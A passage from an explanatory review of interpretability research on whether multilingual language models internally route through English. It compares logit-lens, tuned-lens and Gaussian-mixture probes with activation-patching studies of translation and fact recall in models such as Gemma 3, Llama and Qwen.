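The first term is the same for every prompt. If it favors English tokens, "flower" will beat 花 even when $h'$ supports both equally. The logit lens does favor some tokens regardless of the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compares the lens's average predictions with the model's final ones in GPT-Neo 2.7B and finds a gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model is 0.0068 bits. These gaps are measured over all tokens together, so they don't establish that the lens favors English.

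Other experiments show that what can be read from a state can differ from what the model uses. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed steering vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a capital city or translating into Spanish, and tried them on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the right answers at any layer of the unsteered model. The threshold for success was low, an accuracy above 10%. A small neural network trained as a decoder found the answers in five of these 10 cases. Conversely, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports features that change a probe's classification of whether a model is being truthful without changing the model's behavior.

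### Three probes on the same states

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Deniz Bayazit, Badr AlKhamissi and Antoine Bosselut tested how much a model's apparent inner language depends on the probe used to read it. They applied three probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Apertus 8B, which scored highest among the base models on multilingual exam questions.

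One probe was the plain logit lens. Another was the tuned lens, whose trained correction consists of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$P_l(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U(A_l h + b_l)\big)_t$$

Bayazit and colleagues trained theirs on web text balanced over 27 languages.

The remaining probe does not use the output matrix at all. A Gaussian mixture model describes a set of points as overlapping clouds, each with a center $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. The experimenters ran up to 100 texts per language through the model and fitted one cloud per language at each layer. A new state then gets a probability for each language $\ell$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a cloud at that point:

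$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

If a French sentence produces a state where English sentences usually lie, this classifier labels it English.

For copying, cloze and translation prompts, the experimenters added up the logit-lens probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in each language. When Llama 2 7B translated between two non-English languages, the English answer kept a relatively high probability across the layers. That probability was lower in Aya 23 8B and lower still in Apertus.

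They also used ordinary text, including exam questions in ten languages, none of them English. Here they generated short continuations from the middle-layer readouts and had a separate program identify the language. The classifier needed no continuation, since it works on the states directly. In the second half of the layers, the probes gave different results:

| Probe | English | Language of the question |
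|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | most, and more than on the prompts with known answers | least |
| Tuned lens | much less | favored |
| Gaussian mixture | much less, above all from halfway to three quarters of the depth | favored, though a third language sometimes led |

The logit lens and the classifier differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 8B. At depths where the classifier already favored the language of the question, the logit lens still showed a clear share of English. In Apertus, both showed little English.

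The probes also gave different results for where in the model the language changes. In Llama 2 and Aya 23, the classifier's confidence about the language fell soon after the first layers and rose again from the middle onwards, whereas the logit-lens readings mostly changed late. The classifier can detect English, since its reading for English rose markedly but temporarily in Aya 23. In OLMo 2 7B, which was trained mostly on English, the classifier distinguished the languages through nearly the whole model, even though the logit-lens readings tended towards English.

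Bayazit and colleagues then followed OLMo 2 and Apertus through training, using ten versions of each, saved between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo 2, the classifier separated the languages from the first version on, while the logit-lens readings took the first 20% to 30% of training to settle. In Apertus, both changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training. The two probes rarely agreed on the leading language at any stage, and they agreed least often in Apertus. This low agreement is compatible with both probes finding little English in Apertus, because they can still disagree about which other language leads.

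Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, often uses less multilingual data than the original training, so Bayazit and colleagues expected it to increase the English share. Instruction tuning made little systematic difference to that share, which changed far more during the original training.

The study includes no interventions, and there is no known inner language to check the probes against, so Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot decide which probe, if any, is right.

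The classifier's low English share may look like evidence against a pivot, but the classifier would probably miss one. Suppose that by layer 20 the model has put every French text into an English form and kept a trace of the French. The French cloud at layer 20 comes from exactly such states. With $\bar e$ for the average English form, the centers of the two clouds are

$$\mu_{\text{French}} = \bar e + z_{\text{French}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{English}} = \bar e + z_{\text{English}}$$

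The trace would put a new French text among the French points, so the classifier would label it French even though its content was in English form.

### Whether the tuned lens corrects or erases

The tuned lens moved the readings away from English, which could be a correction. The plain logit lens skips the remaining layers, which is equivalent to treating their contribution as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the logit lens omits it, and $b_l$ can supply it. If a feature lies along one direction at layer 20 and another at layer 32, $A_l$ can realign it.

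Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on information the model uses. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's predictions, then removed each from the hidden states at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects of removal on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good causal evidence for the tuned lens as a predictor, but the test did not concern languages.

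Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they expected it to hide an English detour, and its map is flexible enough to do so. Take a state on the pivot view, made of an English form and a signal for Chinese output, $h = e_{\text{FLOWER}} + z_{\text{Chinese}}$. The tuned lens gives token $t$ the score

$$u_t^\top A_l\, e_{\text{FLOWER}} + u_t^\top A_l\, z_{\text{Chinese}} + u_t^\top b_l$$

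Training can make the first term high for words meaning "flower" in any language and the second high for all Chinese words, so that only 花 scores high on both. The lens would then combine the concept with the output language before the model has done so. It would also output 花 if the first part of the state were a language-free concept. Finding no English with a tuned lens is therefore not evidence against a detour through English, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their tuned lens may have partly hidden one.

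A lens's output also depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle state would alter the final state, averaged over a set of texts. They fitted one version on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English version gave "London" and the Chinese version gave the Chinese word for London, 伦敦.

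On 80 prompts in Qwen, the English and Chinese versions gave different top tokens 51% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. In Ministral 3 8B, they differed 64% to 100% of the time. Two versions fitted on different texts in the same language differed there only 1% to 10% of the time. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the layers was Latin with the English version and Chinese with the Chinese version. This switch became less frequent when He and colleagues used 300 fitting texts instead of 100, but the top tokens differed about as often. Lenses closer in design to the tuned lens also disagreed.

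He and colleagues then broke each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. When the lenses' top tokens differed, the same feature still contributed most to both tokens in 44% of the Qwen cases and about 60% of the Ministral cases. For example, "London" and its Chinese equivalent, 伦敦, shared a top feature. In such cases the lenses agree on part of the content, and the language of the word depends on how the lens was built.

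The plain logit lens is not fitted to any text, so this result does not apply to it directly. But it uses the model's own output matrix, which Llama 2 learned from mostly English text.

### When hidden states crowd into a few directions

Geometric probes such as the Gaussian classifier have a different weakness. The hidden states of many models are anisotropic, which means they point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly, and most of their variation lies along a few directions. Two random states may then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, whatever the texts they come from are about.

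Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested how this affects four measures of how much languages share. They used 21 models from five families and parallel sentences in ten languages. As a check, they trained each model on tasks in English, tested it in other languages, and correlated the results with each measure:

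| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with performance in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap | the languages of a state's five nearest neighbors | 0.90 |
| Average neuron-wise correlation | the activity of single neurons on translated sentences | 0.84 |
| Gaussian mixture dominance | the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own | 0.52 |
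| Centered kernel alignment | the pattern of distances between sentences in each language | 0.14 |

Centered kernel alignment scores barely differed between models. All 21 scored between 0.58 and 0.73, including OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English. Only local overlap still predicted performance when Holmström and colleagues compared models within the same family.

The Gaussian measure failed in two opposite ways. Before fitting the clouds, it keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation. At the highest-scoring layer of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, this left two directions out of at least 1,024. The languages looked mixed because the measure had discarded the directions that distinguished them. A separate classifier identified a text's language correctly 96% to 99% of the time from the discarded directions, but did no better than chance from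 the two that were kept.

In XGLM 4.5B, by contrast, the variation was spread over more than a thousand directions. XGLM scored 0.03 on the Gaussian measure, the same as OPT 6.7B, although its local overlap was higher (0.44 against 0.15) and it did much better than OPT in other languages.

Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% rule. No model appears in both studies, so it is unclear how much the problem affects their results. If the states of Llama 2 and Aya 23 are equally crowded, the early mixing of languages could be an artifact, and the steady separation in OLMo 2 may resemble the result for XGLM. Counting the directions kept at each layer would be a simple way to check.

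Holmström and colleagues did not test the logit lens, which uses the whole state and so cannot fail by discarding directions in this way. Crowding could still affect it through the constant term $Uc$, if the direction that all states share gives English tokens higher logits. Subtracting the average state before decoding would show how much of the English readout depends on that term.

### Disturbing the inner language

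If a model depends on its inner language, disturbing that language should reduce its accuracy. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (Ozaki, Hiraoka et al., 2025) tested this with LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The models answered fill-in questions about translation and about countries and their cultures, with 2,000 questions for each language or language pair. The questions came after unrelated text in English, Japanese or Chinese about a region's history and culture, with an instruction to act as if in that region. This filler took up between 20% and 100% of the model's maximum input length.

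They used the logit lens to measure how steadily each model kept to one language in the second half of its layers. For language $v$, with $P_{l,v}$ for its probability at layer $l$ and $KL_{l,l+1}$ for the change in the readout between neighboring layers, the score is

$$S_v = \frac{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})\, KL_{l,l+1}}{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})}$$

The sums include only steps into a layer where another language leads. A low score means consistency, and the language with the lowest score counts as the inner language. If inconsistency harms performance, accuracy should fall as scores rise, giving a correlation near −1.

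The correlations for the culture questions ranged from −0.97 to 0.98. Three cases with English questions show how little the pattern held:

| Model and filler | Inner language as filler increases | Accuracy at 20% and 100% filler | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3, English | English throughout | 0.22, 0.17 | −0.97 |
| LLM-jp-3, Japanese | Japanese, then English | 0.15, 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3, English | English throughout | 0.29, 0.12 | 0.98 |

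Gemma 3 lost more than half its accuracy while its inner language stayed English and its score stayed at about 0.02. LLM-jp-3's inner language switched from Japanese to English with little change in accuracy. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that good performance does not always require a consistent inner language. Translation seemed more sensitive. In one set of tests with LLM-jp-3, the correlations were −0.59, −0.85 and −1.0 for the three filler languages.

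These numbers are weak evidence, because each correlation is based on only five points and Gemma's scores hardly vary. The formula would also give no score to a language that led at every layer, because both sums would be empty. The label "inner language" may therefore not match the language that leads the readout.

The larger problem is that the filler changes the prompt rather than a chosen part of the hidden state. A very long, irrelevant passage can lower accuracy by distracting the model, whatever language it uses internally, and may change the readout for unrelated reasons. The results are evidence against using the logit-lens language to predict performance, but they do not establish whether later layers use an English form.

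Testing whether a state that reads as English also functions as English requires intervening on the state. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares the logit lens with activation patching on the same prompts, for translation out of English, and finds that the two methods mostly agree on the layers where English appears. In that setting, at least, the English readout coincides with a change that affects the output.

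## Whether the English signal carries meaning or only selects an output language

The English readings in the middle layers could have two sources. A model may hold the meaning of a text in an English form, as the pivot view says, or it may hold a signal to write in English that has nothing to do with what the text means. The logit lens cannot distinguish them. If a state is the sum of a language-free concept and a signal for English output, the score of "flower" is

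$$u_{\text{flower}}^\top h = u_{\text{flower}}^\top z_{\text{FLOWER}} + u_{\text{flower}}^\top z_{\text{English}}$$

The first term is high for words meaning "flower" in any language, and the second is high for English words in general. Only "flower" scores high on both, so it ranks first in the readout even though the concept is not in English.

Activation patching can test whether the English signal carries meaning or only selects an output language, because a signal that only selects the language should work just as well when it comes from a run on a different sentence. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer ran this test in *Language Defaults Before Content*.

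### Pairing a good translation with a bad one

Qian and Scherrer's main model is Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and translates many sentences well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They took sentences that exist in both languages and graded the model's translations with xCOMET-XL, a neural network that scores translations from 0 to 1. They kept the 550 sentences that scored at least 0.9 from Hindi and less than 0.5 from Kashmiri. For each sentence, the Hindi run served as the donor and the Kashmiri run as the receiving run.

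Each prompt contains five solved examples, then the sentence to translate, then the name of the target language followed by a colon. The experimenters copied the state at this colon, one layer at a time. They intervened only while the model computed the first token of its answer.

They built 22 such pairs of directions:

- In seven pairs, both directions have the same target language. The patch cannot change the output language, so any improvement has to come from the content.
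- In nine pairs, the source language is the same and the targets differ, for example English to Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) and English to Swedish. These pairs show when the output language changes.
- In six pairs, both source and target differ.

A successful patch could transfer the content of the sentence, the output language or both. To find out which, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors:

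| Donor | What the receiving run gets | What a success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | the state from the good translation of this sentence | nothing, since the state can carry both content and language |
| Another sentence | the state from the good translation of a different sentence | that the effect depends on the content of this sentence |
| Average | the average over all good translations, rescaled to the usual length | that the effect depends on any one donor sentence |
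| Difference of averages | its own state, plus the average good state minus the average bad one | that the patch works only by erasing the original state |

An average of many different vectors is shorter than a typical one, so without rescaling, the average might fail only because it is too short.

### English first, content one layer later

In six pairs, the donor prompt asks for English and the receiving prompt asks for another language. Qian and Scherrer measured how far each patch moved the output towards the correct English translation. Their score, chrF++, compares short strings of characters and words with a reference translation and runs from 0 to 100. Before layer 15, every patch gained less than 2 points. Then the gains rose sharply:

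| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Another sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference of averages | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Using a donor run on a different sentence made no measurable difference. Depending on the pair, 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English. The part of the state that switches the output to English at layer 16 therefore contains none of the sentence's meaning, and adding a single direction reproduces its effect. Any English text scores above zero on chrF++ because English sentences share many short strings, but the xCOMET scores rose at the same layer.

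The content of the donor sentence first matters at layer 17. In the seven pairs with a common target language, a state from the same sentence improved the translation by 1.79 points at that layer, while a state from another sentence made it worse by 2.35. The gap between the two kinds of donor state grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17 and persisted almost to the end of the model. From layer 17 on, a state from the wrong sentence evidently carries some information about that sentence into the translation.

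These effects are small, partly because the output was already in the right language. The patch also directly affects only the first token of the answer. The model can still use the source sentence for the rest, so "content" here mostly means how the translation should begin.

The effect was much larger on Belebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test in which the model reads a passage and picks one of four lettered answers. Qian and Scherrer used 943 questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Without a patch, accuracy in the weaker language was 0.10. Patching in the state from the same question in the stronger language raised it to 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. At layer 17, a state from another question gave 0.26 and an average state gave 0.24, about what guessing would achieve. The donor language was not English in six of the nine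 language pairs, so English donors alone cannot explain the result.

The content in this test is the letter of the model's answer: A, B, C or D. The jump at layer 17 shows when that choice reaches the final position, which may be long after the model has understood the passage. The letters are also the same in every language, so there is no output language to switch. Qian and Scherrer say that English comes before content in this task too, but the task can confirm only the layer at which content arrives.

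When the donor prompt asked for a language other than English, the output usually changed at later layers and less often. Most of these changes began at layers 22 to 24. A Chinese donor switched at most 44% of the outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and a Hindi donor switched 42% from Khmer to Hindi. Between closely related languages, the peak was 12% (about 18 sentences) for Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% (about 12 sentences) for Ukrainian to Russian.

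The low figures for related languages may come from the experiment's design. Many Swedish and Norwegian sentences can begin with the same word. If the patched first word fits both languages, nothing in the visible text favours Swedish, and the rest of the prompt still indicates Norwegian. An English word at the start of a Chinese translation is a much stronger cue to continue in English.

### The same order in Qwen and Llama

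Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Advantage of the same sentence over another, at the switch | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| The same advantage, one layer later | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |
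| Reading accuracy at the last layer, same question as donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, another question as donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The steps came in the same order each time, but they were less distinct in Llama 3.1. Its switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13, and the choice of donor sentence already made a small but reliable difference at layer 13. This agrees with the word-translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B seemed to compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

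The late layers in the table are less certain than the others. They come from the two pairs of related languages, where few outputs changed, and Qian and Scherrer calculated the layer only from those outputs.

### Sparse features do not reproduce the switch

If sparse autoencoders had a few features for "write in English", experimenters could remove them and see what depends on them. Qian and Scherrer looked for such features in Gemma, using autoencoders that reconstruct its states with 90% to 96% accuracy. They took the difference between the average donor state and the average receiving state and measured how much of it the 50 most relevant features could express. The share was 80% at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, the layers where the difference switches the language.

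The experimenters then changed features directly, after checking by hand which texts activate each one. They removed the features for the receiving run's language, added those for English, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%, the same as without any intervention, while using full states or averages produced 76% to 97%. Using up to 100 features or four times the strength did not raise the share.

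A test of the pivot view that uses sparse features could miss part of the English signal. If someone removed every feature labeled "English" and the model still translated French into Chinese, the signal might have survived in a direction that the autoencoder doesn't represent. This problem may not affect all sparse features, though. Lindsey and colleagues changed the output language of Claude 3.5 Haiku by swapping features found with a different kind of network.

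Qian and Scherrer report the reverse for related languages. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features express 91% to 95% of the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk, or between Russian and Ukrainian, but changing features does not change the output language. They conclude that a signal can be easy to express in features without affecting the output at the same position. But copying the full state changed only 6% to 7% of these outputs, compared with 0% to 3% when nothing was copied, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce.

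The autoencoders were more useful for confirming the layer at which sentence content appears. The experimenters subtracted the sentence-specific features from each donor state and kept those shared by at least 90% of sentences. This improved the result by 4.60 points at layer 16 but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 at layer 28. Sentence-specific features therefore begin to help at the same layer where the same-sentence donor starts to give better results.

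Switching the language with features also failed in Qwen, but Qwen's autoencoders reconstruct only 45% to 73% of a state. Llama's reconstruct only 26% to 55%, which was too little to run the test.

### Is English really the default?

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 a default, which suggests that the model leans towards English before it takes account of the requested language. The patching results do not establish this, because all the donor states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English and may just have carried that request.

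The difference of averages even counts against a default common to all runs. Suppose that every state at layer 16 contains the same default $d$ and a part $r$ that depends on the requested language. For a donor that has to write English and a receiving run that has to write Chinese, the difference is

$$(d + r_{\text{English}}) - (d + r_{\text{Chinese}}) = r_{\text{English}} - r_{\text{Chinese}}$$

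The default cancels out in this difference, but adding the difference was still enough to switch the output language. The states at layer 16 must therefore already differ depending on whether the prompt asks for English.

English could still be a default in a weaker sense. Later layers may produce English unless the state contains a signal for another language, and the English donor may work because it lacks that signal. Lindsey and colleagues described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some features suppress English words when the prompt is in another language.

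Other languages also switch early. Qian and Scherrer group English with other well-resourced languages in Latin script, whose onsets lie at layers 15 to 17. Their list of pairs includes only one clear case, a Russian-to-German donor in a Kashmiri-to-Chinese run, with 200 sentences. But this donor produced German, which should not have happened if the state at layer 16 could only select English.

The paper's appendix gives better evidence for a default by applying the logit lens to runs whose prompts ask for other languages. When Gemma translates from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of tokens in Latin script stays near 0.50 up to layer 15, then rises to 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. The probability of English function words (small grammatical words that exist only in English) rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and falls to 0.03 by layer 33. So English words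 are prominent at some layers even though the model has to write Nynorsk. When the target is Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stays between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then reaches 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

However, the source sentences in these examples are in English, so the English words may come from the source. The timing also fits less well than Qian and Scherrer suggest. English function words have almost no probability at layer 16, where the patch switches the language, and peak six layers later. The signal that selects English may therefore be separate from the English words decoded by the lens. The sum at the start of this section is consistent with this delay, since an English word needs both terms for a high score and content arrives only at layer 17, though a word like "the" needs little content.

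Ablation offers another test of the output-language label because it needs no English donor. *Translation Heads* sets to zero the 1% of attention heads in Gemma 3 12B that contribute most to the choice of output language. The model then switched between several languages within a sentence when translating from English, but it still wrote English when translating into it, though the translations got worse. The paper attributes this asymmetry to a strong English default, which the language heads have to override. That explains why English output survives, but it doesn't explain the mixing, because if English were the only default, a model that had lost the signal for French should have written English.

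Other interventions also led to a variety of languages:

- *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes switches to Spanish, French or Russian after the experimenters deactivate the neurons associated with English. Some answers stay in English.
- In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, deactivating the neurons that move states towards the output language often produced gibberish. Some answers were coherent but in another language, often one close to the language of the question. For example, an Italian answer turned into English and a Japanese one into Chinese.
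- *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes exchanging activations between Hindi and English in Llama 3.2 1B. When the exchange covered neurons specific to the native script, many Hindi texts continued in fluent English. The inserted activations may explain the English, but they cannot explain why some texts switched to Bengali.

These are mostly selected examples, so they don't show how often each language takes over. A preference for several well-resourced or related languages, strongest for English, fits them better than a single default language does.

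### Recalling a fact in another language

A translation prompt already contains the content the model has to express. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied a task in which the model has to supply the content from memory. They used XGLM 7.5B and EuroLLM 9B, which predict the next token as Llama does, and mT5-xl, which has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the answer. They tested facts in English and ten other languages, but left out some languages for some models because there were too few correct answers.

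A factual prompt has a subject, such as Russia, and a relation, such as "capital of". Fierro and colleagues copied the state at the last token from an English run into another run, layer by layer, in three kinds of pairs. Suppose the English donor prompt asks for the capital of Russia:

| The receiving prompt asks for | Answer after the patch | What the copied state carried |
|---|---|---|
| the language of the United Kingdom, in English | "London" | the relation, but not the answer |
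| | "Moscow" | the answer |
| the capital of the United Kingdom, in Spanish | "London" | the output language, but not the answer |
| | "Moscú" | the answer, but not the output language |
| the language of Russia, in Spanish | "Moscú" | the relation, but not the output language |
| | "Russian" | the output language, but not the relation |

The results for EuroLLM show how often each mixed answer appeared, as a share of the examples in which the experimenters could recognize it:

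| Receiving language | Language without answer | Answer without language | Relation without language | Language without relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| Russian | 63.5% | 4.6% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| Korean | 75.7% | 0.1% | 71.4% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 65.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| Vietnamese | 16.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 8.0% |

In most languages, information about the relation reaches the last token first, followed by information about the output language and then the answer. XGLM showed the same order. Vietnamese is the exception in EuroLLM, whose training languages do not include it.

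The first pair of columns is evidence against another explanation for "Moscú" in the last pair, that the copied state already contained the answer in a language-free form and the Spanish run then put it into Spanish. If that were so, "Moscú" should also have been common when the receiving prompt asked for the capital of the United Kingdom, but such answers were rare.

In mT5, the relation and the language arrive in roughly the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because the decoder can attend to the encoder's finished states at every layer, so collecting the relation first has no advantage. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the states of earlier tokens are still changing, so the last token may collect each piece of information when it is easiest to read.

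### Instructions in the form of a vector

Fierro and colleagues describe the state at the last token as a function vector, because it tells later layers which relation to look up and in which language to answer. The term comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who used it for something more specific. They gave a model solved examples of a task, such as naming capitals or translating English into French, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer recognizable. By putting back the average output of one head at a time, they found the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

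$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{(l,j) \in A} \bar{a}_{l,j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{l,j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $A$ is the set of chosen heads. It contains 10 heads in the small model GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B.

Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model carry out the task. In Llama 2 70B, it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector has little effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer. The state that switches Gemma to English works similarly, since the same state works for any sentence and later layers supply the words.

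Experiments have given conflicting results on how much a function vector specifies the output language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for translation from English into Spanish, German or French and added them to prompts with 120 English words. Each vector raised the rank of the correct translation in all ten languages they tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the words for "password" that became more likely included the Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech ones. Removing a vector's direction from the model's activations lowered the rank of translations in several languages and changed accuracy on other tasks by at most 1 or 2 points. In the three models, 6 to 8 of the 10 most important attention heads were the same for every translation direction.

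The way of choosing heads favors this result, because shuffling the French answers removes the link between each word and its translation but leaves the answers in French. The procedure therefore selects heads that carry the instruction to translate and can miss heads that carry the output language. A higher rank is also a weak measure, because a word can move up thousands of places and still be far from the top.

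*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found a stronger effect of language. It computed function vectors for antonyms from English and French prompts. When Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty", the English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points, while the French vector mostly raised the first tokens of French words. A vector from other attention heads, selected for having similar outputs across prompt formats, raised "sweet" by 54 points even when it came from French prompts. The test prompts also contained examples of translation into French, which made French answers more likely from the start. The effect was negligible in the smaller models.

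*Translation Heads* shows the clearest separation between language and meaning, with hardly any overlap between the attention heads for each. Of the heads in the top 5% for either role, only 13% were in the top 5% for both. A vector from the meaning heads for one pair of languages worked about as well for other pairs, except those with Wolof, a language the model writes poorly. A vector from the language heads mostly decoded to words connected with its own language, such as "Québec" for French. So the instruction to preserve the meaning and the choice of output language come largely from different components.

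### Why the studies report different orders

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language reaches the final position before the concept, and they note that Fierro and colleagues report the opposite order for facts. Qian and Scherrer's results put content between English and the other languages. Most of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares:

| | Word translation | Fact recall | Sentence translation |
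|---|---|---|---|
| Models | mainly Llama 2 7B | XGLM, EuroLLM | Gemma 3, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Output language of the donor | Italian | English | English in six pairs, other languages in nine |
| State copied | final quotation mark | last token of an unfinished sentence | colon after the target language |
| What counts as content | the concept of the word | the relation, then the answer | how the translation begins |
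| Order | language, concept | relation, language, answer | English, content, most other languages |

In word translation, the donor and receiving prompts both ask for a translation, so patching could not show when the instruction to translate arrives. It may well arrive before the output language, as the relation does in factual recall. The concept of the word corresponds to the answer there, and the two studies agree in that both arrive after the output language.

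Dumas and colleagues obtained a different result when they replaced states at the word to be translated rather than at the last token, because the word's position holds the concept from early on. All the orders in the table describe when information reaches the last token, which may be later than when the model first computes it.

Qian and Scherrer's English donors fit the same order, since the switch to English comes one layer before the content. An early signal for Italian in Llama 2 is unsurprising, because Italian is a well-resourced language in Latin script, like German, which was in Gemma's early group. The order seems to reverse in Gemma for languages such as Chinese, Russian and Khmer, which the model selects only after the content appears. Neither of the other two main experiments used such a language as the donor's output language.

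### What the orders mean for an English pivot

A model that works through English needs to hold the content before putting it into the output language. Gemma follows this order when it translates into Russian or Chinese, with content reaching the last token at about layer 17 and the output language becoming clear at about layer 24. For the roughly seven layers in between, the content has to be in some form other than a finished Russian or Chinese word. That form could be English, which fits the peak of English words at layer 22 of the Nynorsk run. It could equally be a language-free concept alongside a signal that favors English. The four donors show whether a state carries content, but not in what form.

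An early signal for the output language makes an English stage less necessary, because the model could express the concept in that language at once, but it doesn't rule one out. In Llama 2 7B, the output language reaches the last token at about layer 12, but English words lead in Wendler and colleagues' readings until about the last five of the 32 layers. The information that the output should be in Chinese could therefore be present long before the model uses it.

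In fact recall, the order seems to be stronger evidence against a pivot, because if the language arrives before the answer, the model can recall the answer directly in that language. But all the donors in that experiment were English prompts, whose answers would not need converting from English. A Russian prompt would be a more informative donor, with its state copied into a Korean run at each layer. If the Russian run first recalled an English answer and later converted it, then at some layers the copied state should give the Korean run the right answer without yet changing the output language to Russian.

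Fierro and colleagues also looked for the layers at which the models extract the answer. They applied the output matrix to the output of each attention block and each MLP, and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs often produced that token before any attention block did, except in English, where attention did most of the extraction. This suggests that the models recall facts differently in other languages. A pivot through English would also explain the result, because attention might first retrieve an English answer, which this measure does not count, and the MLPs might then translate it.

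Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, argue that the model first recalls a fact in English and then translates it. They asked Llama 3.2 3B factual questions in five non-English languages, including Japanese, Korean and French. When the model answered correctly, the logit lens ranked the English answer highest at about layer 21, and the answer in the question's language overtook it only in the last layers. In about a fifth of the failures, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model never produced its translation.

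Lu and colleagues then tried to repair those failures. They averaged the states from prompts that ask for the translation of an English word, subtracted the average state for factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. Among runs with a correct English answer in the middle layers, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. The vector is an average over many facts and languages, so it cannot have supplied the answers. The model already had the content in these runs but lacked a signal to turn it into the right word.

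This intervention targets the step that the pivot view describes, and it shows that the later layers can use a state that reads as English to produce a word in another language. But the vector would help just as much if translation prompts and factual prompts both led to a language-free concept by layer 21. To show that the later layers convert English, an experimenter would have to change the state's English-specific features while leaving the answer intact.

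## Whether the results extend to reasoning in several steps

Translating "fleur" or recalling the capital of Russia takes one step, and some readers would hesitate to call that reasoning. Answering "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" takes two steps. The model has to work out that Harper is a citizen of Canada and then recall that Canada's capital is Ottawa. Canada is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

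This is a better test of the language a model reasons in because the model never has to output the bridge. When the middle layers decode to "flower" on the way to 花, the English may be part of preparing the output word. A model answering the Harper question in Korean has to produce a name for Ottawa, but not for Canada. If it still represented Canada in an English form, and the second step failed without that form, it would be reasoning in English in the sense most people have in mind.

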